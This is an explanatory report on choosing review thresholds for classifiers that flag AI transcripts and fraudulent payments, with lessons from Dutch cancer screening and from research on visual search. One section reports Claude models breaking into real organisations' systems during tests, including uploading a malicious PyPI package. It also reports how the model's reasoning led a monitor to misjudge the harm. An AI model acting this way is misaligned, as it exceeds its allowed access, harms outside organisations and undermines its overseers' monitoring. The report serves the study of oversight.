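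Vis compared five ways of finding the right threshold on synthetic data that imitated three laundering schemes. The recommended method, bisection, tests the middle of the possible thresholds, discards the half that the result rules out, and repeats. With 20 possible thresholds, five tests are enough. Bisection needed the fewest reviews and ended close to the true threshold. But the experiments used samples of 264 transactions, and a sample of that size from the band of 60 to 79 would have a 41% chance of containing no violations. An operator whose violations are rare would need larger samples or fewer bands.

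### The bias from labelling only flagged cases

If reviewers read only flagged cases, they learn only of violations that the classifier flagged. In the first round, they would know of 60 violations, all scored 80 or more, and the detection rate would appear to be 100% rather than the true 60%.

Medical researchers face the same problem. In *Screening for colorectal cancer*, a Dutch trial of stool tests by Hol, Wilschut and colleagues, people who tested negative did not have a colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a camera), so the researchers could not estimate what share of cancers the tests detected. They could still approximate the share of healthy people who tested negative, because nearly everyone is healthy. The same approximation works for the false positive rate in the example, because treating all 999,000 unread transcripts as harmless changes its denominator by only 40 cases.

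Reading a random sample below the threshold corrects the bias if the operator knows each case's chance of being in the sample. A violation found among cases that had a 10% chance of being read stands for ten violations, nine of them unread. If *q* is the chance of reading a case, the estimated total is

total violations = sum of 1/*q* over the violations found

Suppose the team also reads 1,000 random transcripts scored below 60 and finds nothing in them.

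| Score | Transcripts | Read | Chance of being read | Violations found | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 60 | 60 |
| 60 to 79 | 9,089 | 900 | 9.9% | 3 | 30 |
| Below 60 | 989,911 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

The estimated detection rate at a threshold of 80 is now 60 out of 90, or 67%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 60 out of 63, or 95%, which is almost as misleading as having no sample.

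The remaining error comes from the bottom band. A sample of 1,000 has only a 1% chance of including one of the band's ten violations, and if it did, that one violation would count as 990. Weighting makes the estimate correct on average over many samples, but it can't make up for finding so few violations. Any single estimate is nearly always somewhat too low and occasionally far too high.

The sample also has to be random in practice. If reviewers skip long transcripts or pick the ones that look interesting, each transcript's actual chance of being read no longer matches the recorded one. Deng's scheme for approving and blocking payments relies on such samples. It requires that cases be chosen independently of their hidden outcomes and that every case in a score range have the same chance of selection.

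Retraining the classifier on biased labels does further harm. The new version learns to separate violations from harmless cases among cases that already scored high, but learns nothing about the kinds of violation that scored low. A few labels from below the threshold can correct this only if they include some of those violations.

### The Dutch bowel cancer screening programme

The best-documented example of a threshold that changed partway through a programme is Dutch screening for bowel cancer. In 2014 the programme began sending people a stool test every two years, starting with a few age groups between 60 and 76. The test measures blood in micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of faeces (µg/g). Anyone at or above a cut-off is referred for a colonoscopy, which can find cancers and advanced adenomas, growths that may become cancer.

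The Dutch programme started with a cut-off of 15 µg/g, chosen after pilot studies. A national information system collected the results and reported them every week. *Real-time monitoring of results during first year of Dutch colorectal cancer screening* (Toes-Zoutendijk, van Leerdam and colleagues, 2017) reports that, within months, the system showed that more people were taking part than planned (71% instead of 60%), more of them were testing positive, and fewer of those who tested positive had anything wrong. Clinics could not keep up, and waiting times grew.

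Officials considered reducing the demand by raising the cut-off, postponing some age groups, or leaving out older people. A model predicted that raising the cut-off would preserve more of the expected reduction in cancer deaths than the other two options. In July 2014 the programme raised it to 47 µg/g. The figures below are adjusted for age, except the planners' expected figures.

| | Expected at 15 µg/g | Actual at 15 µg/g | Actual at 47 µg/g |
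|---|---|---|---|
| Share who tested positive | 6.4% | 10.6% | 6.7% |
| Precision (cancer or advanced adenoma) | 51.6% | 42.1% | 49.1% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 people tested | 4.5 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| Advanced adenomas found per 1,000 | 23.8 | 30.8 | 20.6 |
| Colonoscopies that found neither, per 1,000 | not given | 50 | 26 |

Demand for colonoscopies fell by 37% and false positives fell by 48%. The number of cancers found per 1,000 people fell by 23%, but this compares two different groups of people. The programme had stored every score, so Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues could also calculate that, among people tested in the first half of the year, the higher cut-off would have missed 132 of the 911 cancers (14.5%) and 31.3% of the advanced adenomas.

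The stored scores also give the yield of each band. The last column below is an estimate from the published precision figures.

| Score in the first half of 2014 | People | Cancers | Advanced adenomas | Colonoscopies per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 µg/g or more | 9,369 | 779 | 2,968 | about 10 |
| 15 to 46 µg/g | 6,433 | 132 | 1,351 | about 39 |

The lower band required about four times as many colonoscopies per cancer found, compared with 18 times as many readings per violation in the running example. About 29% of its colonoscopies still found a cancer or an advanced adenoma, so dropping the band meant missing some of these.

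A team can calculate the effect of raising a threshold in this way because it has already examined the cases it would give up. Shahidi, Gentile and colleagues (2016), in *Correlating Quantitative Fecal Immunochemical Test Results with Neoplastic Findings on Colonoscopy*, did the same in British Columbia without changing the programme. Raising the cut-off from 10 to 20 µg/g would have missed 13.6% of the cancers found. A team can't calculate the effect of lowering a threshold this way, because nobody below the old cut-off had a colonoscopy. The yield there is unknown until someone examines a sample of those people.

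Storing scores also keeps later statistics comparable. *Socioeconomic differences in participation and diagnostic yield*, a study of who takes part in the Dutch programme, reports everyone's results at a threshold of 47 µg/g, including those of people screened at 15 µg/g.

The programme had another source of labels that most operators lack. Missed cancers usually cause symptoms eventually, and researchers can find them by linking screening records with the Netherlands Cancer Registry, as *Factors associated with interval colorectal cancer after negative FIT* describes. Toes-Zoutendijk, Kooyker and colleagues (2020), in *Incidence of interval colorectal cancer after negative results*, counted cancers diagnosed between a negative first test and the next one. According to Healio's *CRC rates low after negative FIT regardless of cutoff* (2019), the age-adjusted two-year rate was 9.5 per 10,000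 people at the low cut-off and 13.8 at the high one.

Without that adjustment, the difference disappears. The low cut-off group had 126 such cancers among 111,800 people and the high cut-off group had 418 among 373,312, which is about 11 per 10,000 in both. The people tested in the first half of 2014 were older and so more likely to develop cancer, which hid the benefit of the lower cut-off. An operator comparing missed violations before and after a threshold change also needs to check whether the mix of users has changed.

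Registry data can also give a detection rate. *Risk factors and clinical consequences of interval cancers* counted 546 cancers diagnosed within two years of screening in Scotland, where the cut-off is 80 µg/g. Of these, 289 (53%) followed a positive test.

Repeating the test finds some of the cases that a higher threshold misses. Kooyker, Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues (2020), in *The second round of the Dutch colorectal cancer screening program*, followed the same people to their next test in 2016, when everyone had a cut-off of 47. After the first round, the test had found 11.8 more cancers or advanced adenomas per 1,000 people in the group with the lower initial cut-off. After the second, the difference had fallen to 7.0. The researchers did not yet know whether the cancers found two years late were still at an early stage. People of 75 and 76 had no second test, so a later round could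 not find what the first had missed in them.

The first score also predicted the second result:

| First score | Cancer or advanced adenoma found in the second round, per 1,000 people |
|---|---|
| 0 µg/g | 5.6 |
| Above 0 and below 15 µg/g | 30.2 |
| 15 to 46 µg/g | 120.3 |

Kooyker and colleagues suggest retesting people just below the cut-off sooner. An operator could likewise recheck accounts sooner if their transcripts score slightly below the threshold, which takes less work than reading all of those transcripts now. But this depends on people coming back. 93% of the people who took the first Dutch test also took the second, while a user who has finished stealing a database may never return.

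The published reasons for the change are not quite consistent. The 2017 paper argues that the change was meant to restore the intended balance of benefit and harm, and that colonoscopy capacity was not the only consideration. The 2020 paper gives reducing demand for colonoscopies and reducing false positives as main reasons. If capacity grew, only the aim of reducing demand would be a reason to lower the cut-off again. A record made at the time should therefore state what change in circumstances would reverse the decision.

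### Late labels and expiring evidence

Labels often arrive long after the cases they describe. A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer disputes it. By then, fraudsters and customers may have changed their behavior.

Deng proves that old labels and current scores can't establish the current error rate by themselves. Two situations could produce identical records up to today, while none of today's unlabelled decisions are wrong in one and all of them are wrong in the other. The operator has to assume some limit on how fast things change. Deng builds that assumption into the test for approving payments automatically:

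upper limit from the sample + allowed change per day × average age of the labels ≤ limit on errors

In one of Deng's examples, a random sample of 6,643 payments contained 85 frauds. With a margin for sampling error, the fraud rate was at most 1.906%, just under the 2% limit. The labels were 15.2 days old on average. If the fraud rate could rise by 0.01 percentage points a day, the upper bound would rise by 0.15 points to 2.06%, so the system would have to send those payments to analysts.

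Small allowances for change therefore greatly reduce the share of decisions the system automates. On the same dataset of online payments, that share was 84.4% with no allowance, 71.1% with an allowance of 0.01 points a day and 5.4% with 0.05 points a day.

An allowance that is too small can make the test approve automation it should reject. Deng simulated samples from payments whose current error rate was slightly above the limit. The test wrongly approved automation in at most 4.1% of trials with the correct allowance, up to 61% with half that allowance, and up to 99.96% with none. Too large an allowance made the test reject many safe cases. Deng found that the history in these datasets was too sparse to show what the allowance should be, so someone has to choose it as a matter of policy.

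Combining samples from several periods makes the evidence older. If labels take *d* periods to arrive and the operator combines *W* periods, their average age is about

*d* + (*W* − 1)/2

Suppose verdicts on the band of scores from 60 to 79 take a month, so the four monthly samples are 2.5 months old on average. Their upper limit for the yield is 0.58%, below the 0.625% needed to justify reviewing the band at $50 a case. If the yield could rise by 0.02 percentage points a month, the upper limit becomes 0.63%, and the samples no longer rule out a high enough yield.

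The size of the random sample also involves a trade-off, because a larger sample gives more evidence for automating decisions but takes more of the analysts' time. On the online payments, with labels three days late, analysts had the least total work when they checked 10% of payments at random, and they reviewed 23.2% of all payments. Checking only 5% produced too little evidence to automate as much, and the total rose to 27.0%. Checking 30% raised it to 37.6%. Longer delays left analysts with more work. On the cryptocurrency data, with 20% of transactions checked, the automated share fell from 75.3% with immediate labels to 42.4% with labels seven time steps late. Deng simulated both the checks and the delays, so these results illustrate the trade-off but don't predict what a real bank should expect.

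### New classifiers and users who adapt

A threshold is meaningful only for the classifier that produces the scores. After the classifier is updated, a threshold of 60 may select 5,000 transcripts or 50,000. When Deng replaced one fraud model with a simpler one and changed nothing else, the share of online payments handled automatically fell from 84.4% to 35.6%.

The Dutch programme may have run into this problem without changing its units. The pilots used one manufacturer's test, and the national programme used another's, chosen by public tender. Both gave results in µg/g, so 15 looked like the same cut-off. In a later trial, the two tests performed equally well, but both produced more positives than in that trial's previous round. Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues suspect that the manufacturers had changed the fluid in the collection tube. An operator who rents a model from an AI company faces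 a similar risk if the company updates the model under the same name.

After any change, the operator can run the new classifier on stored transcripts and compare the two sets of scores. Setting the threshold to flag the same number of transcripts keeps the workload steady at first, but the detection rate may change. Suppose 700 of the new classifier's top 1,000 transcripts were also in the old top 1,000, and the other 300 scored between 60 and 79 under the old classifier. Reviewers have read all of the 700, but only about 30 of the 300, which were in the random sample. They can use those 30 to estimate whether the new ranking is better.

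The people under review may also change their behavior to avoid detection. Vis describes a rule that raises an alert when a customer passes on more than 90% of a deposit within seven days, which a criminal can avoid by waiting eight days. Others split large sums into transfers just below a publicly known amount. Moving the threshold catches these people only until they learn the new one. Once they have moved below a threshold, the earlier estimate of the yield there is too low.

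Random sampling makes this kind of evasion riskier, because reviewers may read a transcript whatever its score. If they read 9.9% of the band below the threshold, a user with 20 violating transcripts in that band has an 88% chance of having at least one read. Reviewers can also look for evasion in the stored scores. If transcripts start to pile up just below 80 and become scarcer just above it, some users may have learned where the threshold is.

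### Anthropic's search for unauthorised internet access

No threshold can catch cases that were never scored. In July 2026 Anthropic looked for cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models had reached the real internet, although their instructions said they had no access. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts where it believed this could have happened, and on July 30 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems.

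There was a fourth incident. To save time, Anthropic had used AI agents to work out which transcripts to scan, and they missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, which was to investigate the incidents. When it scanned the missed set, it found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked outside systems in January. Reviewers could not have found this by reading further down the original ranking, because the transcript was not in it.

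Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times the original number. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team (which tests models for dangerous abilities), many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments, and the logs of agents started by other agents. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9%, to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

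Finding the four known incidents was a useful but small test of the search. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of catching all four. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search, so an incident of a different kind might be harder to catch.

Anthropic would learn little about missed incidents from a random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside. By the rule of three, even if a sample of 3,000 contained no incidents, the full set could still contain up to about 472,000. Hiding altered copies of the known incidents among the other transcripts would be a better test of both stages.

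The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* says that almost no other developer could carry out a search on this scale. However, the fourth incident was found through a much smaller step, noticing that the first search had left out some transcripts. An operator with less computing power can still look for such gaps by comparing the number of transcripts each system produced with the number scored.

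Some cases do receive a score, but it is far too low. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the environment was a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not.

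Anthropic tested its new offline monitors, which read the model's reasoning, on the incidents. They caught all but this one, where the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify it as causing no real harm. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in its July report, where it attributed the attacks to the models' belief that the targets were simulated. It later concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

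Correcting such a mistake by lowering the threshold takes a lot of extra reading. If a monitor gives an attack a score typical of harmless work, the threshold has to fall until reviewers receive most of the harmless work too. In the running example, finding the ten violations scored below 60 would take about 99,000 readings per violation.

Changing what the monitor reads is more promising. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, without the earlier reasoning. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the attack. This was part of the investigation, not a test of a monitor, but the result suggests that a second score based only on actions and their results could catch cases that are hard to spot when the reasoning is included. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen also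 caught this behaviour reliably, and the cybersecurity classifiers it runs with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied closely.

### The scan of contractor chats

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes a scan of contractor chats that also covered cases with no record of a flag. About 50,000 people had produced around 133 million exchanges while the filters for biological weapons were off.

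The Next Web reports that 440 of the 1,197 transcripts Claude Sonnet 5 flagged did not come from Anthropic's own teams. Of those, 378 came from exercises in which contractors tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

This is good evidence about the 62 transcripts that staff read in full. It is weaker for the exercises, which someone intending real misuse could have used as cover. Finding no misuse in 30 of the 378 is still consistent with up to 34 cases in the whole group.

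The Next Web mentions no sample of the transcripts that Claude Sonnet 5 did not flag, and without one, or some other test, the detection rate is unknown. The scan also covered only what people wrote, so it might have missed a harmless-looking question that drew a dangerous answer. A second scan that included Claude's answers could have caught it.

A random sample of unflagged exchanges would have the same weakness as in the internet search, because even if 3,000 sampled exchanges were all clean, about 133,000 harmful ones could remain. The exercises offer a better test. Contractors were trying to get harmful answers, so Anthropic could list the exercises that involved biological weapons and count how many the scan had flagged. The detection rate would be 378 divided by the number of those exercises, which The Next Web does not give.

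## Comparing detection with the cost of review

An operator can compare whole designs by how many violations reviewers find and how much they have to read. The table compares three designs for reviewing the million transcripts, assuming reviewers recognise 80% of the violations they read. It leaves out the resources needed to produce the first score, which all three designs use.

| Design | Model reviews | Human readings | Violations found | Readings per find |
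|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything scored 80 or more | 0 | 1,000 | 48 | 21 |
| Read everything scored 60 or more | 0 | 10,089 | 72 | 140 |
| Run a second classifier on scores of 60 or more, then read what it flags | 10,089 | 581 | 65 | 9 |

With the second classifier, reviewers read 419 fewer transcripts than at a threshold of 80 and find about 17 more violations. If they instead read everything scored 60 or more, they would find a further 7 violations but read about 1,300 extra transcripts for each one.

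### When a different design is best

Suppose a human review costs $20, a model review $0.10 and a missed violation $10,000. The two-stage chain then saves about $635,000 after review costs, compared with $518,000 for reading every transcript scored above 60 and $460,000 for reading every transcript scored above 80. The chain saves the most until a model review costs about $11.70, after which reading everything above 60 saves more. If a human review costs $50, the chain saves the most until a model review costs about $18.70, after which reading only the transcripts above 80 saves more.

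An operator who only wants to spend less than the 1,000 readings cost needs a stricter limit on the cost of a model review. The chain is cheaper than those readings only if a model review costs less than about 4% of a human one, or $0.83 when a human review costs $20. A powerful model reading a very long transcript could cost that much.

The better choice also depends on the cost of a missed violation. At the original prices, reading everything scored above 60 is better than using the chain if each miss costs more than about $26,000, because finding 7 more violations then saves more than the 9,508 extra readings cost.

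A change in the reviewers' error rate has less effect if it is the same in every design. At $20 a review, the chain remains the best design whatever share of violations reviewers recognise. The ranking of the other two designs reverses at 61%, below which reviewing the band from 60 to 79 costs more than it is worth. The second classifier's error rate matters more. If it flags fewer than two thirds of the violations it receives, the chain finds fewer violations than reading everything above 80 would.

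*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) varied similar rates in a simulation of reviews for the US food-assistance programme and counted how many jurisdictions could reach a target for payment errors. When AI flagged 60% of detectable errors instead of 80%, 17 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing only flagged cases. Seventeen also reached it when AI still flagged 80% but reviewers corrected only 60% of the real errors it flagged. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised these counts to 25 and 24, respectively, because reviewers could then find errors that the AI had missed.

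The operator in the example can also combine designs. The second classifier drops 6 of the 60 violations scored 80 or more, so it may be better to send that band straight to reviewers and use the classifier only on scores of 60 to 79. Reviewers then read 1,480 transcripts and find about 70 violations, and the net gain rises from $635,000 to about $665,000. At $50 a review, this advantage shrinks to about $3,000.

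Accuracy alone is a poor basis for these comparisons. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a case from READY, a project that measures the cost of oversight, in which two AI systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

### Fewer silent failures in tissue detection

In *SCOUT*, Tommasino and Rinaldi (2026) measured how quickly the workload grows as an operator tolerates fewer misses. Their software finds the tissue in digital images of pathology slides, so later analysis can ignore the empty glass. It sometimes leaves out pale or small pieces, and each slide's score determines whether a person should check the result.

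The procedure for setting the threshold limits the rate of "silent" failures. Slides are organized into case groups, each usually a patient or a single slide, and a group fails silently if it contains a failed slide that the system didn't flag. The procedure starts by flagging every slide in a calibration set of 128 groups, then gradually raises the threshold. At each step, it calculates the probability of seeing so few silent failures if the true rate were at the limit. It stops when this probability exceeds 5% and uses the previous threshold.

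The results below come from a separate test set of 153 slides in 113 groups, 21 of which had failed.

| Limit on silent failures | Slides sent to review | Failed groups flagged | Groups with a silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31.4% | 61.9% | 11 |
| 5% | 71.2% | 95.2% | 3 |

Halving the limit therefore more than doubled the review work. Flagging 7 more failed groups took about 61 more slide reviews, or nearly 9 per failed group, compared with fewer than 4 for each of the first 13. About 17% of the additional groups flagged at the stricter setting had failed, close to the 18.6% for all groups, so reviewers would have done about as well in that part of the ranking by picking groups at random.

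The score was still useful at the 10% limit, where it left 11 groups with silent failures. Flagging the same share of slides at random would have left an average of 16. The detection rates are uncertain because there were only 21 failed groups. The 61.9% detection rate is compatible with a true rate from 38% to 82%.

A flagged group can also contain failures that the system missed. At the 10% limit, 8 failed groups had no flagged slide, and another 3 had at least one flagged slide but also a failed slide that the system missed. A reviewer who checked only the flagged slides would not have seen those failures. An operator who reads only an account's flagged transcripts faces the same problem.

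The limit applies to the share of all groups, not the share of unflagged groups that failed, which was 10.4% at the 10% setting. Like Deng's limit on fraud among approved payments, the limit gives little protection if set above the base rate.

### Inspecting cases only on arrival

Hassanzadeh and colleagues calculated how much detection a bank loses by checking payments only on arrival instead of ranking the whole day's batch. In their model, payments arrive at random, at a rate that varies with the time of day, and their scores are independent of one another. An inspector who never makes mistakes can check a fixed share of the expected number of payments.

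With a fixed threshold, the detection rate is approximately

*D* × min(*k*/*s*, 1)

where *D* is the share of frauds above the threshold, *s* is the share of all payments above it, and *k* is the share that the inspector can check. The best fixed threshold is the one at which *s* equals *k*, as in the capacity rule. In the running example, a team that can read 1,000 transcripts but sets the threshold at 60 instead of 80 would use up its budget after about a tenth of the traffic and detect only 9% of violations, even with perfect reviewers.

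Even the best fixed threshold leaves some capacity unused, because the number of cases above it varies by chance. If the number scoring 80 or more varies randomly around 1,000, then on average about 13 cases per period will arrive after the budget has run out.

An adaptive threshold, which depends on the time of day and the number of inspections left, reduces this loss. The inspector checks a payment only if its score is higher than the expected benefit of saving the inspection for later. The threshold is low when many inspections are left, and it falls to zero at the end of the day, when an unused inspection is worth nothing.

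Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested both methods on online payments, 3.5% of which were fraudulent. There were about 3,200 payments a day, and the inspector could check up to 20% of them. The adaptive threshold's detection rate was within 1 percentage point of what the inspector could have achieved by waiting for the whole day's payments, and the fixed threshold's was within 5 points. The quality of the classifier mattered more than the choice of threshold, because a weak classifier used up inspections on harmless payments early in the day.

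A bank with a good score therefore gains little by waiting. But this result depends on a reliable forecast of arrivals, and the model excludes events that arrive in groups, such as a coordinated attack.

### Why reviewers miss rare violations

The comparison so far assumes that reviewers recognise the same share of violations in every queue. Experiments on visual search suggest that they recognise a smaller share when violations are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images resembling those at airport security. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

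In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) repeated the experiment and got similar results but explained them differently. Their volunteers missed 10% of targets at a prevalence (the share of images with a target) of 50%, 19% at 10%, and 31% at 2%. A second group could press a key to change their previous answer, which reduced the misses to 4%, 10% and 10%. Many volunteers had apparently seen the target but pressed "no" out of habit. In later experiments with harder searches, people still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, even when they had to slow down and could correct their answers.

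Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect applied to radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, and cited a laboratory study that found no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, then tested it in a working clinic. Over nine months, they secretly added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists. About 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one session, so half the mammograms showed cancer, and they missed 12% of the cancers. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed.

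The radiologists also knew that the second session was an experiment, so prevalence wasn't the only difference. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. False positives were also lower in the clinic (20% compared with 27%), although the difference could be due to chance. Together these results suggest that reviewers have their own threshold and raise it when violations are rare, which moves them along their ROC curve.

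If people reading transcripts also miss a larger share of violations when violations are rarer, the ranking of the designs changes. Violations make up 0.9% of the queue above 60 and 13.9% of the queue from the second classifier. Suppose reviewers missed 31% of violations in the first queue and 19% in the second, as Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers did at a prevalence of 2% and 10%. They would find 62 violations by reading all 10,089 transcripts in the first queue and 66 by reading only 581 in the second. Those miss rates come from people looking at pictures for a few seconds and may not apply to reading text. But if reviewers recognise 80% of violations in the shorter queue, they have to recognise at least 72% in the longer one to find as many.

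Raising the share of violations in a queue may not help reviewers catch a kind that is still rare. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used data from millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game about checking luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If nearly all the violations are insults, reviewers may become good at spotting insults and still miss the one database theft.

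Too many violations in a queue can also increase false alarms. Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* quotes an experiment in which 98% of simulated bags contained a target. False alarms increased because people had become too ready to say "yes".

### Planted cases, second readers and other remedies

Simply warning reviewers that violations are rare doesn't seem to help much. Fleck and Mitroff told their volunteers how common the targets would be and warned them against saying "no" automatically, but those without a correction key still missed 31% of the targets. *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features* describes an earlier experiment in which people's error rates followed the true prevalence rather than the prevalence they had been told to expect, which they may not have believed.

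Planting known violations among the real cases has better support. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 real trials. Adding 50 practice trials, after which the students learned the right answer, made them better at finding the Ts in the real trials. This worked whether the practice trials came all at once or one at a time, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

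Their other experiments suggest that planted cases work mainly by making targets seem more common, and less through the feedback. The planted cases also have to resemble the real targets. When students looked for both a T and an O, they improved most on the letter that appeared more often in the practice trials. An operator who plants only obvious violations may therefore improve detection of only those violations.

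Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews an earlier series of seven remedies. Only bursts of practice trials with many targets raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection compared with having two people read each image. A second reader is therefore a serious alternative, though planted cases may still be useful to an operator who cannot afford one.

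To raise the share of violations to 10%, an operator would have to add about 1,020 planted cases to the queue above 60, but only 44 to the queue above 80. Violations already make up more than 10% of the queue from the second classifier. Even there, planted cases let the operator measure what share of violations reviewers recognise, which the example assumes to be 80%. Airports already do this with software that projects images of weapons into x-rays of real luggage, and screeners who do badly have to take more training.

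Becker and colleagues cite one study in which adding a second reader reduced the effect of rarity and one in which it did not. A second reader can find more violations even if the effect remains. In the example, a second person could read the roughly 516 transcripts in the shorter queue that the first did not identify as violations. If their errors were independent, the two would find about 78 violations in about 1,100 readings, which is more than a single reader finds in all 10,089 transcripts. Their errors probably aren't independent, but the second reader needs to find only 44% of the violations the first missed to bring the total to 72.

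This arrangement counts a case as a violation if either reader says so. Majority voting is riskier when violations are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that pooling several people's judgements usually reduced errors but did not remove the effect of rarity. In one experiment where 10% of cases were targets, individuals missed more than half the targets, and adding more judgements did not reduce the misses. If three people each miss 60% of violations independently, their majority vote will miss about 65%.

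Changing the question reviewers answer may also help. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people pointed to the item that most resembled the target instead of saying whether a target was there. The effect of rarity disappeared, but people now picked a suspect in every display. When people in a later experiment also had to decide whether their suspect was a target, the effect returned. For transcripts, reviewers could mark the most suspicious passage and grade it, and the operator could use planted cases to set the threshold for those grades. This would avoid the yes-or-no decision, but it would need testing.

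*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards improved detection of rare targets, but prevalence had a stronger effect than reward. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to wandering attention. Becker and colleagues suggest that planted cases might show when a reviewer's attention is slipping and they need a break.

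### False alarms and displayed scores

Reviewers may also stop taking flags seriously after too many false ones, as Axelsson feared. This problem is distinct from the tendency to miss violations when they are rare, but the two are hard to separate in practice, since a queue with few violations is also full of false alarms. Raising precision should help with both.

False alarms also take up time. *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, a field experiment on phishing at a government ministry, points out that asking staff to report suspicious emails can burden the IT department with harmless ones. The ministry's security staff did not report this as a problem and wanted to receive every doubtful email, because they judged that a false report would do much less harm than a successful attack.

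A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. They dealt with 12 of 24 defects that came in the task immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between, though these numbers are small. Participants were also often highly confident after missing a defect, so an operator shouldn't judge reviewers' performance by their confidence.

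Showing reviewers the classifier's score could make this worse. They may skim a transcript marked 62 but look for problems in one marked 97. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites decades of research on "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, and argues that people are unlikely to notice what a trusted system leaves out. That research is a reason to worry about displaying scores, but it doesn't test the effect of hiding them.

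Deference would also distort the labels that the operator uses to choose the next threshold. Suppose reviewers who see the scores recognise 90% of violations in the band above 80 but only 60% in the band from 60 to 79. They would find 54 violations in the upper band and 18 in the lower, so the lower band would seem to contain a quarter of the two bands' violations when it contains a third. At $20 a review, reviewing the lower band would no longer be worth the cost, although it would be if reviewers recognised 80% of the violations there.

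The argument for showing reviewers the score is that it contains information. A reviewer who can't decide about an ambiguous transcript should be more suspicious if it scored 97. An operator can keep most of this benefit by asking for a verdict before revealing the score, asking again afterwards, and recording both verdicts. To test whether showing scores affects how often reviewers recognize violations, the operator could plant the same low-scoring violations in two queues and show scores in only one. About 80 planted violations in each queue would give a good chance of detecting a fall in recognition from 80% to 60%.

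### Delay and harm to people wrongly investigated

The number of readings doesn't measure how long violations continue while reviewers work through the queue. Suppose a team reads 200 transcripts a day, starting with the highest scores. It finishes the queue above 80 in five days and the second classifier's queue in about three, but the queue above 60 takes about 50. The 24 violations it finds between 60 and 80 wait an average of 28 days. If each violation causes $100 of damage a day until someone finds it, the delay costs about $79,000 in the queue above 60 and $9,000 in the second classifier's queue.

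The count also leaves out the people whose harmless transcripts were read by reviewers. The next table assumes that reviewers wrongly judge 1% of harmless transcripts to be violations.

| Design | Harmless transcripts read | Wrongly judged violations | Correct share of "violation" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything scored 80 or more | 940 | 9 | 84% |
| Read everything scored 60 or more | 9,999 | 100 | 42% |
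| Second classifier, then read what it flags | 500 | 5 | 93% |

If the team reads every transcript that scores above 60, it will accuse more harmless users than violators. Before suspending anyone, it would need to recheck the 172 transcripts that reviewers judged to be violations, which is little work compared with the first 10,089 readings.

An investigation can harm someone even if it clears them. It may delay their payment, interrupt their work or expose private conversations to a stranger. Each reading in the band from 60 to 79 costs $20 and prevents an average loss of $26.40. If each reading also does more than about $6.40 of harm to the user, the band is no longer worth reading.

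The burden of review falls unevenly on users. A security engineer whose ordinary work looks suspicious may come under review every month, while most users never do. The second classifier reduces the total number of investigations, but if it makes the same mistakes as the first score, people like the engineer will make up a larger share of those still investigated. The operator can find these users by recording how often reviewers have investigated and cleared each account, and can use their cases to improve the score.
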